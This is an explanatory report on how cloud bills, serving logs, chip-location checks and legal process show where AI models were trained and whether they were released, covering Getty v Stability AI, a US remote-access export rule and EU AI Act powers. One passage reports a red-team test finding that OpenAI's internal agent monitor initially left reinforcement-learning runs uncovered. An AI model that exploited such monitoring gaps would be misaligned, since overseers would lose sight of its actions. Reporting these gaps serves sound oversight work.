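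Login records show the network address someone connected from, which may not reveal where that person was. If the Berlin engineer first signs in to a company server in California, the cluster in Norway may record only the Californian address. The investigator would have to find the earlier connection in the California server's log and compare it with office entry records or travel bookings. Jobs that start automatically are harder to link to a person's location, since the engineer who scheduled one may have been on another continent when it ran.

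A user's network address can also give the wrong location. Many people use a virtual private network, or VPN, which passes their traffic through a server elsewhere, and large companies often send all their offices' traffic through one country. In the dispute over customers in Germany, a single request from a German address would be weak evidence that someone there had used the model. The Berlin insurer's signed contract, the German tax number on its invoices and its daily requests would be much harder to explain if nobody in Germany had used it.

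No log or chip measurement shows a customer's headquarters. The serving log might accurately list a Singapore company with a Singapore bank account, even though its parent company is in Beijing. To find the parent, an investigator has to trace the customer's ownership in company registers and accounts, sometimes through several holding companies. The date matters here too, because a customer can acquire a foreign parent overnight without changing its account, staff or use of the chips.

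### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Bills and inventories depend on the honesty of whoever keeps them. A check based on signal delay depends on physics instead. It has four steps:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the answer.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that particular chip.
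4. The landmark measures the round trip and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a landmark in Oslo receives a reply from one of the developer's chips in 3 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 kilometres of Oslo. That rules out the United Kingdom but doesn't prove the chip is in Norway, because part of Sweden is also within 300 kilometres. Landmarks in other cities can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

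The estimate is usually much less precise than the formula implies, because cables don't run in straight lines, equipment along the route adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The method works well for telling Norway from Singapore, but badly for telling Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

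These errors all make the chip look farther away than it is. An operator can delay an answer but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a quick answer is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow answer may only mean that the connection was slow. The main way to fake a quick answer is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the landmark, so the check's reliability depends on how well the chip protects that key.

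Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from signal delay. Data-centre operators would be able to choose whether to install it. An optional check is most useful to an operator that wants to prove its chips are where it says. The US Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required location verification for advanced chips under export control.

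A location check also shows only where a chip is at the moment of measurement. A chip found to be in Norway today could have been in Britain three years ago, so a court looking into an old training run would need stored results from that time. The result identifies the chip but doesn't show who rented it or what it computed.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The British case shows how hard it can be to prove afterwards where a model was trained. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had taken millions of pictures from Getty's websites without consent and used them to train the model. The High Court's ruling, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), is the main source for what followed.

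British copyright covers acts in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to prove that Stability had copied its pictures there during training and development. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*, Getty initially argued that the pictures had been downloaded onto servers in the UK, while Stability said the training took place on cloud services overseas.

The background facts in the judgment involve several countries. Stability was an English company, incorporated in November 2019. Stable Diffusion was based on research by academics in Munich and Heidelberg, who had published the code and weights of an earlier model. Stability was not responsible for that model, but its own technical expert said the German group's work provided the structure and code underlying the first version of Stable Diffusion.

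The computing power came from a third company. Robin Rombach, one of the researchers from the German group, reached an agreement with Emad Mostaque, the founder of the English company Stability. Stability gave Rombach and a colleague access over the internet to a cluster that it rented from AWS, an American company. We therefore can't tell where the chips were from Stability's registration, or where the researchers were when they used the cluster from their university affiliation.

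Stability tried to end Getty's training claim before trial, but the High Court refused on 1 December 2023, in a decision Lambert discusses in *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The law firm Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that the court saw reasonable grounds to believe further disclosure might clarify where the training occurred. At that stage, Getty needed only a realistic prospect of finding the evidence.

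The evidence never appeared, and Getty abandoned the claim shortly before closing submissions in the twelve-day trial in June 2025. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, describes Getty's concession in two ways. She writes in one paragraph that Getty acknowledges there is "no evidence" of training and development in the UK, and in another that it is "now accepted" that they did not take place there. A missing record would explain only the first statement. Either was enough to end the claim, so the judge did not have to decide whether copying millions of pictures for training was lawful.

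At the same time, Getty dropped its claim over the model's outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. Its database claim also ended, because it depended on the claims about training and outputs.

In a similar dispute, a claimant would want records beyond the cluster's cloud bill. If staff in London downloaded the pictures and then sent them to chips abroad, the bill would show only the foreign chips, but the copying in London might still infringe. Transfer logs, the data set's storage history and staff laptops could reveal that first copy. The website's owner may also have evidence, because web servers commonly log the network address that downloads each file. That address identifies the machine, which may be a rented server far from the person controlling it.

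Getty's abandoned claim left open whether the location of staff matters, since Getty conceded the facts and the court did not have to decide. If an engineer in London instructs a server in Norway to download a picture, the copy is in Norway, but the decision to make it was taken in the UK. A lawyer could argue that the engineer's part in the copying was an act in the UK, and login records would then matter as much as the chips' location.

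### Importing a model

Getty kept a claim that did not depend on where the training occurred. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, importing or dealing in an infringing copy can infringe copyright if the company knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article.

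The High Court agreed that an "article" can be intangible, according to a case summary on Mondaq. A file of model weights could therefore qualify in principle, even without being physically imported. But the judge held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy, even briefly. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its pictures, and the weights had never contained a copy. As Sidley summarises the ruling, using infringing copies to make something doesn't make the result an infringing copy.

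Even complete transfer logs proving that a developer sent a model to Britain are therefore not enough for this kind of claim. If the ruling stands, a company that trains a model like Stable Diffusion abroad does not infringe copyright by importing it to supply in Britain. The result could differ if a model's weights contain recoverable copies of its training data, but showing that would require examining the model, because logs and bills don't record what the weights contain.

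The country of training decided one of Getty's claims, but its trade mark claim depended on where people used the model. Getty argued that people in the UK who used Stable Diffusion normally would sometimes get pictures with Getty watermarks. The claim succeeded only in part, and Sidley describes the infringement the court found as historic and limited.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, listed an appeal as pending in May 2026. The appeal could change the law on importing models, but it is unlikely to establish where Stable Diffusion was trained or whether such training infringes copyright, because Getty dropped its training claim before the judge could rule on it.

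### The US rule on remote access

American export law used to depend mainly on where the chips were. In January 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company in China that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data centre elsewhere.

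A new rule, 15 CFR 744.24, narrowed that position on 19 November 2026. It doesn't treat each login from abroad as an export. Instead, it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and related items if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, sets out its main conditions:

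- The data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, to or for the companies concerned.
- The companies have their headquarters in Macau or a country in the US government's D:5 group, or their ultimate parent does. The D:5 group consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China, with Hong Kong.
- The exporter, re-exporter or transferor has "knowledge" of this use at the time of the transaction.

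The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Its users can be too, because coverage depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Berlin subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered even if all its staff live in Germany. The Shanghai office of a company headquartered in California is not covered, although other export controls might apply to it.

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. An operator that never asks who owns its largest customer may therefore have a weak defence. If it asked and checked a company register but received a convincing false answer, its best defence would be its dated records of those checks.

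The rule also covers later changes in use. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and rents them to a Chinese company a year later. According to Morrison Foerster, that change can require a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The new rental agreement might then be a more important record than the export papers.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the curbs exempt recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. An operator relying on this exemption would need evidence of what the chips were running.

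### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes. The export regulations define it as

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate operation separately, as FLOP figures normally do. The H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second already includes this factor, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but each is half as long.

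Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre would exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 with its 759th H100 for these customers. The fictional developer's 10,000 chips, if they are H100s, have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million, or 13 times the threshold. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer are needed to exceed it.

Operators with several sites may have to add up the TPP of those sites. The rule treats data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If three sites each provide 300 H100s to Chinese companies, each has an aggregate TPP of about 4.7 million, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP of 14.2 million exceeds it. Network diagrams and load-balancing settings could show whether they are linked, and therefore which total applies.

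TPP measures computing capacity, whereas the EU and California thresholds for models measure total computation. A customer could rent 750 H100s indefinitely and stay just under 12,000,000 TPP. At 40% utilisation, those chips would complete the fictional model's 6 × 10^24 FLOP in less than eight months. The rule therefore slows large training runs for companies that stay below the threshold but doesn't limit the size of the model they can eventually train.

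This difference also makes monthly chip-hour totals a poor way to check compliance. A bill for 540,000 chip-hours could cover 750 H100s for 30 days, which is below the threshold, or 7,500 for three days, which is about ten times the capacity. The operator would need records of how many chips its customers could use at once.

### The records an operator would need

An operator near the threshold would need to connect its records of how much capacity there is with the customer records that show whose capacity counts. Different departments often hold these records.

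For each customer, the operator would want the legal name, the headquarters, the ultimate parent's headquarters and the dates it checked them. If the customer is a reseller, the operator would need to know whose workloads the chips run, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" the listed companies. Without that information, 800 chips rented to a Singapore reseller could look like ordinary local business even if all of them ran workloads for a company in Beijing.

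An earlier US rule shows how detailed such records can be. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips. The recipient had to check its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant had to list remote users who were located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters there. Billing addresses alone would not have been enough to complete that list.

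On capacity, the operator would want the number and model of the chips reserved for each customer, the TPP of each model, the start and end dates of each reservation, and the connections between its sites. Dates are essential because a small change can trigger the rule. Suppose the Malaysian operator provides 700 H100s to Chinese companies in December, a total of about 11.1 million TPP. If it adds another 100 in January, the total rises to about 12.7 million. A two-month average would not show that increase.

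The total also depends on whether an operator combines its customers' computing. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing for "companies", while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, they exceed the threshold together but not separately. A cautious operator would use the combined figure until BIS or a court clarified the point.

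Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". An operator could therefore lose its next shipment of chips because of a service that it began legally, or thought it did, under the earlier policy. To use the 90-day period, it would need contracts and usage records showing that the service existed before the rule.

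### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. A ban on shipping a chip to China achieves much less if a Chinese company can rent that chip in Malaysia and train the same model. The new rule treats remote access more like a physical shipment. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

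The government is also concerned that the chips themselves could be diverted. The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters can be exempt, subject to reporting. Stan adds that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

Many of the objections concern how the rule works in practice. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding linked sites together are key issues for industry to raise before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. That could reduce legal risk, but sharing work between sites is one of the main ways a cloud company keeps expensive chips in use.

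The firm also calls some of the government's statements "significant but contestable", namely those on the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed. Operators have a reasonable complaint if the government now treats that access as unlawful, since BIS had told companies in opinions since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its regulations. The government can reply that those opinions covered the service itself, and not every export of a chip that a company knew would support it. Records from the original sale would be important in that dispute, especially those showing what the seller knew about the buyer's customers.

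China objects to the whole policy. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An operator with business in both countries could then get into trouble with one government by satisfying the other.

The case for closing the gap is strong if the chip controls are worth having, because remote access to a chip gives a customer most of the benefit of owning it. The headquarters test is also harder to evade than a test based on users' IP addresses, which anyone can change with a VPN. But ownership can be hard to trace, and a customer with something to hide has good reason to rent through a company that looks unconnected.

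### One project under three tests

British copyright law, the EU AI Act and the US rule can all apply to the same project, but each depends on a different place. Suppose a cloud company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to the Berlin subsidiary of a Beijing company. The subsidiary's engineers in London download photographs to a local server, send them to Malaysia and train a model there. The subsidiary then sells access to the model to customers in France.

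| Law | What it asks about location | Answer here | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| British copyright law | Where did the copying occur? | Partly in London, where the engineers downloaded the pictures | Download logs, storage history, login records |
| EU AI Act | Did the model reach the Union market? | Yes, through the sales in France | Contracts, invoices, serving logs |
| US remote-access rule | For whom does the data centre provide computing power? | A company with a parent in Beijing | Ownership filings, rental agreements, chip reservations |

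A bill that places the chips in Malaysia is accurate but isn't enough to answer any of these questions. For the copyright claim, it could even distract the investigator from the copies in London. Under the EU AI Act, the sales in France can place the model on the market wherever the chips are. Under the US rule, 1,000 H100s amount to 15.8 million TPP, so this customer alone puts the data centre over the threshold. Anyone transferring advanced chips to the data centre for this work would need a licence if they knew who the customer was.

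Changing one fact can change one answer without affecting the others. If the engineers had downloaded the pictures directly to Malaysia while working from Berlin, the copyright claim in Britain would probably fail for the same reason as Getty's. If the subsidiary had kept the model out of the Union and sold it only in Japan, there would be little basis for arguing that it had reached the Union market, although the Berlin office's own use could still matter. If an American company bought the subsidiary and moved its ultimate headquarters to California, the US rule would no longer cover the rental, even with the same engineers using the same chips.

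## Can records prove that a model was never released?

Records can show that a developer's known chips had too little spare capacity to run a large public service. They can't on their own prove that no outsider ever used the model, because serving a few customers takes very little computing time and a copy of the weights can run on somebody else's machines. The claim that a model was never released is convincing only if the investigator also has good reason to think the records are complete.

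### Why absence is harder to prove

A regulator needs only one good example, such as the Berlin insurer's invoice and the matching log entries, to prove that outsiders could use a model. To prove that no outsider could, the developer has to account for every saved version, every account and every machine that might have run a copy, over the whole period. In the EU, this includes related versions from the same pre-training run.

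A missing invoice is stronger evidence that a model was never released if the investigator has seen more of the developer's invoices. Suppose a release would have produced exactly one invoice, and the investigator has a random half of the developer's invoices. If the model was released, the investigator has a 50% chance of missing that invoice. An investigator who thought release was 50% likely and finds no such invoice should therefore lower that estimate only to 33%. With 99% of the invoices, the estimate falls to about 1%.

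A lack of invoices is stronger evidence against a release if the model would have had many customers. If twenty customers had each received an invoice, the chance of finding none of those invoices in a random half of the developer's records would be about one in a million. However, records are seldom missing at random. A cloud company that resold the model may have issued all twenty invoices itself, and free trials produce none. An investigator can test whether the developer's own set of invoices is complete by checking that the invoice numbers run without gaps and that the amounts add up to the revenue in its accounts.

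The lack of any public trace is good evidence that a model was not released as a public app, because users and journalists would have noticed, but it does little to rule out a private deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, points out that looking at public products would miss large private deployments.

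A developer can make its claim easier to support by narrowing it. "We supplied no customer in the Union before 1 July" requires far fewer records than "we never released it to anyone".

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The best available method is to apply compute accounting to the developer's whole fleet of chips:

1. List every AI chip the developer owns or rents.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period.
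3. Subtract the chip-hours that records assign to training, inference, testing and idle time.
4. Work out how large a service could have run in the time that is left.

Baker and colleagues favour counting chips because AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, whereas electricity has countless uses and stored weights or data fit in a small room.

Suppose the fictional developer finished its model in January and says the model was never released. In a later 30-day month (720 hours), it trains a successor of the same size. Its 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours that month, and its records account for 96% of those chip-hours.

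| Use | Chip-hours | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the successor | 4,210,000 | Training-run log |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,800,000 | Training-run log, job-scheduler record |
| Staff use of the finished model | 500,000 | Serving log |
| Testing | 250,000 | Job-scheduler record, test reports |
| Idle time and repairs | 152,000 | Chip telemetry, maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 288,000 | None |

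If each chip can process 500 tokens a second, the 288,000 unexplained chip-hours are enough to process about 0.5 trillion tokens (288,000 × 3,600 × 500). The Berlin insurer used 40 million tokens a month, so the developer could have served nearly 13,000 customers of that size for a month.

Missing chip-hours don't prove that the model was deployed, because ordinary record-keeping also leaves gaps, for instance when a job crashes before the scheduler records its end. The pattern of the missing time helps to distinguish such gaps from deployment. Spread evenly across the chips, 288,000 chip-hours come to a little under an hour per chip per day, which would fit short gaps between jobs. The same total could also be 400 chips running continuously all month, which looks much more like a model serving users. In ambiguous cases like this, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification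 and then, if necessary, investigating the particular machines or staff more closely.

### How large a service the figures can exclude

To exclude a service, the investigator has to show that it would have needed more time than the records leave unexplained:

chip-hours needed = tokens / (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

The answer depends heavily on the assumed speed, so the table gives two.

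| Service, in tokens a month | Share of the fleet at 500 tokens a second | Share at 2,000 tokens a second | Does a 4% remainder exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million (the insurer) | 0.0003% | 0.0001% | No |
| 400 million (ten such firms) | 0.003% | 0.001% | No |
| 100 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% | No |
| 1 trillion | 7.7% | 1.9% | Only at the lower speed |
| 5 trillion | 39% | 9.6% | Yes |

An investigator should use the fastest realistic speed, because faster chips can run a larger service in the same gap. Speed depends on the model, the chip, the number of requests handled at once and the kind of request, since chips process a prompt much faster than they generate an answer. At two operations per parameter per token, an H100's 16-bit peak would allow about 4,900 tokens a second for this model. No real service would reach that speed, but at that speed the 4% remainder could hold slightly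 more than 5 trillion tokens, and the method would not rule out anything in the table.

The two sides in a dispute could agree on the model's speed by running it on a few chips of the same type, with realistic requests. If each chip produced 500 tokens a second, the remainder would have to be below about 56,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the fleet's total, to rule out a service of 100 billion tokens a month. At 2,000 tokens a second, it would have to be below 0.2%.

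Better record-keeping might achieve that, but it won't rule out a free trial with ten firms, which at the lower speed would need about 222 of the 7.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues intend their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that small deployments could fall within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors. They also expect AI to need less computation over time for the same abilities, so a margin that seems tolerable this year could conceal a more capable service later.

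### How far to trust the explained hours

The 96% needs as much checking as the 4%, because a training job can occupy chips for longer than its calculations require. One solution from Baker and colleagues is to credit each declared job only with the time an efficient run would have taken, calculated from its declared FLOP and a deliberately high utilisation. The successor's 6 × 10^24 FLOP took 4.21 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. At 50%, which they describe as common for training, the same work would need only 3.37 million. The investigator would then treat another 840,000 chip-hours as unexplained, almost three times the original remainder, even if the developer was honest and its software was merely slow. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false alarms and suggest assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and helping them reach it.

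Another option is to estimate the number of operations from electricity use:

total operations = power × operations per unit of energy, added up over time

However, a chip's efficiency varies with the job and even with the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. An error of that size for the fictional fleet would be 72,000 to 144,000 chip-hours, up to half of the unexplained time.

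Meters inside the chips could count operations directly. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that do this, but that they are meant for debugging and would be weak evidence against a dishonest owner. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Investigators can also check whether each job's power use and data traffic match what they would expect from it, though methods for classifying workloads make some errors.

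Counting chip-hours isn't enough for inference, because a chip that serves staff may be running at half capacity and could also process customers' requests without adding any chip-hours. At 500 tokens a second per chip, the 500,000 chip-hours of staff use in the example could process 0.9 trillion tokens. If the serving log lists only 0.6 trillion, a third of that capacity is unexplained, even though the table counts all the hours as explained. That capacity may have gone unused, and power readings would help to show whether it did.

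A developer's records can also cover less of its activity than their name suggests. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour, as it stood on 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), that system did not cover reinforcement-learning runs when the test began, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of their output between March and June. OpenAI later extended its coverage and, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

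Runs outside this monitoring could still have ordinary training logs that recorded their computing time. But the monitor's archive omits those runs, so it isn't a full list of what OpenAI's models did before July, and later monitoring can't fill the gap. An investigator therefore needs to know when each record system began to cover each kind of work.

### Chips missing from the list

Even perfect records of some chips cannot show what other chips are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the search for undeclared uses of known clusters from the search for undeclared clusters. They argue that the overall check is about as strong as its weakest part, since a dishonest developer would choose the violation hardest to detect.

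Their main proposal for finding undeclared chips is to track a random sample of chips from manufacture to disposal, confirming each one's location and owner. The sample has to come from the manufacturer's records because the developer's inventory would omit undeclared chips. If the manufacturer sold the developer 10,600 chips but the inventory lists only 10,000, the other 600 could provide 432,000 chip-hours a month, one and a half times the unexplained remainder.

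An inspector who picked 100 serial numbers at random from the sales list would have a better than 99% chance of choosing at least one of those 600. If only ten chips were missing, the chance would fall to about 10%. At 500 tokens a second, those ten chips could still serve more than 300 customers like the insurer.

No complete register of this kind exists yet. Baker and colleagues expect chips already in use to be a problem, though investigators might trace many of them retroactively. They also suggest exempting people who own only a few chips. A manufacturer's list won't show which chips the developer bought second-hand or through another company unless somebody recorded each change of owner.

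Satellite images, equipment suppliers' documents and financial audits can all help to find a hidden data centre, but the study rates them as supplements because an owner could build underground or spread the chips over many small sites. A large secret project would also have many potential witnesses among its staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a small deployment needs only a few people, so testimony is least reliable for the same services that are too small to show up in chip-hour records.

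### Copies that run elsewhere

Suppose the developer sends the model's weights to a partner in Japan, which runs them on 50 of its own chips. The developer's records could account for every chip-hour it used, even if the partner served customers every day. The same would be true if the developer released the weights for download.

Network transfer logs are the obvious place to look for such a copy. The fictional model's active weights take up 200 gigabytes, but the developer may have a compressed version half or a quarter that size. The investigator should therefore look for outgoing transfers of 50 gigabytes or more, including files sent in parts. A large developer may have many innocent transfers of that size, and the logs don't record a disk that somebody carries out of the building.

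Access permissions are often more useful because the investigator can start from the file. If only twelve accounts could ever read the full weights, and the storage system's log links every complete read to a known job, there are few ways someone could have made an unrecorded copy. The investigator needs the history of those permissions, since today's list won't include an account that the developer removed last year.

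Records of who had permission to send requests to the model can also help detect small services that chip-hour accounting misses. If the gateway's history shows that no outside account ever had access to any version, a secret trial with ten customers is unlikely, however little computing time it would have needed. Outsiders could still have used staff accounts or reached the model through a product that sent requests under the developer's own name.

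A hosting agreement, licence or evaluation agreement identifies an organisation that may hold a copy of the model, and that organisation's records can confirm whether it received one and what it did with it. The absence of a contract is weaker evidence, because outsiders can also get a copy through an informal trial or theft. Theft probably wouldn't count as a release under laws that apply only when the developer supplies the model or makes it available.

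Future hardware might make such copies useless. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt weights so that only chips with special security features can decrypt them. This might let an investigator confirm that every use is known. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features are secure enough.

### Owned and rented chips

If the developer owns all its chips in one data centre, the investigator can walk through the building and check them against a single inventory. But the developer wrote nearly all the other records. From the manufacturer's delivery records and the electricity meter, the investigator can confirm only roughly how many chips were running, not which model they ran.

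When a developer rents from several clouds, the investigator has more independent evidence. If three providers bill the developer for 4,000, 4,000 and 2,000 chips, the developer can't easily understate any of these numbers. But no provider can confirm that the list of providers is complete. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed all their relevant training runs, let alone every chip they rent.

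When a cloud company resells a model, as AWS does with Claude Mythos Preview, the chips that answer customers' requests may belong to the cloud company and never appear on the developer's rental bills. The investigator would then have to look for the resale contract and for payments from the cloud company to the developer.

The developer's outgoing payments can reveal a compute provider that it left off its list. Renting 500 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $900,000 a month, which should be visible in the developer's bank statements. A subsidiary or business partner might have paid instead, so the search has to include their accounts.

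## How do regulators and courts obtain and judge these records?

Nearly all of these records belong to the developer, its customers or the companies that rent chips to it, so an outsider needs legal authority to see them. EU regulators can demand many of them from the developer. In the United States, investigators can use subpoenas, legal orders to produce evidence, while private claimants mostly have to sue first. A court then decides whether it can consider each record and how much the record proves. Cloud bills are usually the easiest to obtain and admit. An expert will probably have to defend a classifier's result.

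### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers must give it their technical documentation on request, according to the Commission's guidelines. Article 91 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess whether a provider has complied. Each request must state its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

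Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the model's parameter count, the computing resources and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy use, all of which are useful for checking a compute total. The documentation must also include the release date and methods of distribution, so a developer that has released its model should have a record of both. The Commission would want contracts or serving logs to check that record.

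If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. An evaluation may show what a model can do, but not who was using it at a particular time in the past.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks the rules on models, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for withholding a serving log. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the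 Act.

These powers are weakest when deployment itself is in dispute. Article 91 applies to providers, and a developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. A developer that says it never released its model could therefore argue that it doesn't have to answer. The Commission would then need evidence from elsewhere, such as a customer's invoice, or proof that the developer had already released another version from the same pre-training run.

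A cloud company that only rents out chips isn't the model's provider, so Article 91 of the EU AI Act doesn't let the Commission demand its billing records. The Commission would have to get them from the developer or ask the cloud company to cooperate. The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests, and the Act protects trade secrets in the responses, so an investigation could run for months before outsiders heard of it.

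### Subpoenas and civil discovery in the United States

A private claimant in a US federal court gets most of its evidence through discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant material. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers documents and data that the opponent controls, and Rule 45 allows subpoenas to outsiders, such as a cloud company. Requests have to be proportionate to the case, so a claimant who alleges that German customers used a model in March could reasonably ask for that month's serving log, but probably not for every log since the company began.

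The text of requests and answers can be evidence too. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, warns companies that using AI creates records with their own retention periods and their own ways of being subpoenaed.

State attorneys general and many federal agencies can often subpoena records before anyone sues. So can federal grand juries, which investigate possible crimes. A company can't refuse to hand over its business records on the ground that they might incriminate it.

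Under the Stored Communications Act, the government can obtain cloud bills more easily than the files a customer stores in the cloud. With a subpoena, it can get a customer's name, address, network addresses, type of service and means of payment. It generally needs a warrant for the contents of stored files, which would include a training-run log in the developer's rented storage. A private claimant can't force the cloud company to disclose those contents and has to ask the developer for them.

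Prosecutors may also start with the developer. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies* (2017) reports that in December 2017 the US Justice Department told prosecutors to ask a company for its data before approaching its cloud provider. This respects the company's control over its files but alerts it to the investigation, so it could alter or delete records. To guard against that, the government can first require the cloud provider to preserve its own copy for 90 days, and can extend this for another 90. If investigators obtain both copies, they can compare them.

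The volume of data is another obstacle, since a serving log may contain billions of entries. A developer will probably use AI to find the relevant ones. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that prosecutors often demand details of how companies use such software to select documents. The developer should therefore record how it searched as well as what it found.

### Records held in another country

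The fictional developer rents its chips in Norway, so some of the records may be there too. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. US investigators can therefore send their order to the owner of the Norwegian data centre if it is an American cloud company. If the owner is a Norwegian company with no presence in the United States, they will usually need help from the Norwegian authorities.

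The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The location of the data doesn't matter, so a German prosecutor could order a cloud company to produce records stored in Norway if the company offers its services in the Union.

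Under this regulation too, billing records are easier to get than content. Authorities can demand subscriber data, which includes billing and payment details, when investigating any criminal offence. For content and most traffic data, the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be listed in the regulation. As in the 2017 American policy, authorities must normally approach the company that controls the data before the one that stores it.

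The regulation covers only criminal proceedings, so the AI Office can't use it to investigate a breach of the AI Act. It also applies to data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of what they offer. An ordinary cloud company would meet that condition, but a company that rents out only chips and expects customers to store their data elsewhere could argue that it doesn't.

### A cloud bill in an American court

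A party that offers a record in a US federal court must first authenticate it by providing enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the record is what the party says it is. The record may also be hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof that it is true. Courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

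Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts business records from the rule against hearsay. The company must have made the record at or near the time of the event it describes, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, and must have made and kept such records as a regular part of its business. The judge can still exclude the record if the opposing party shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

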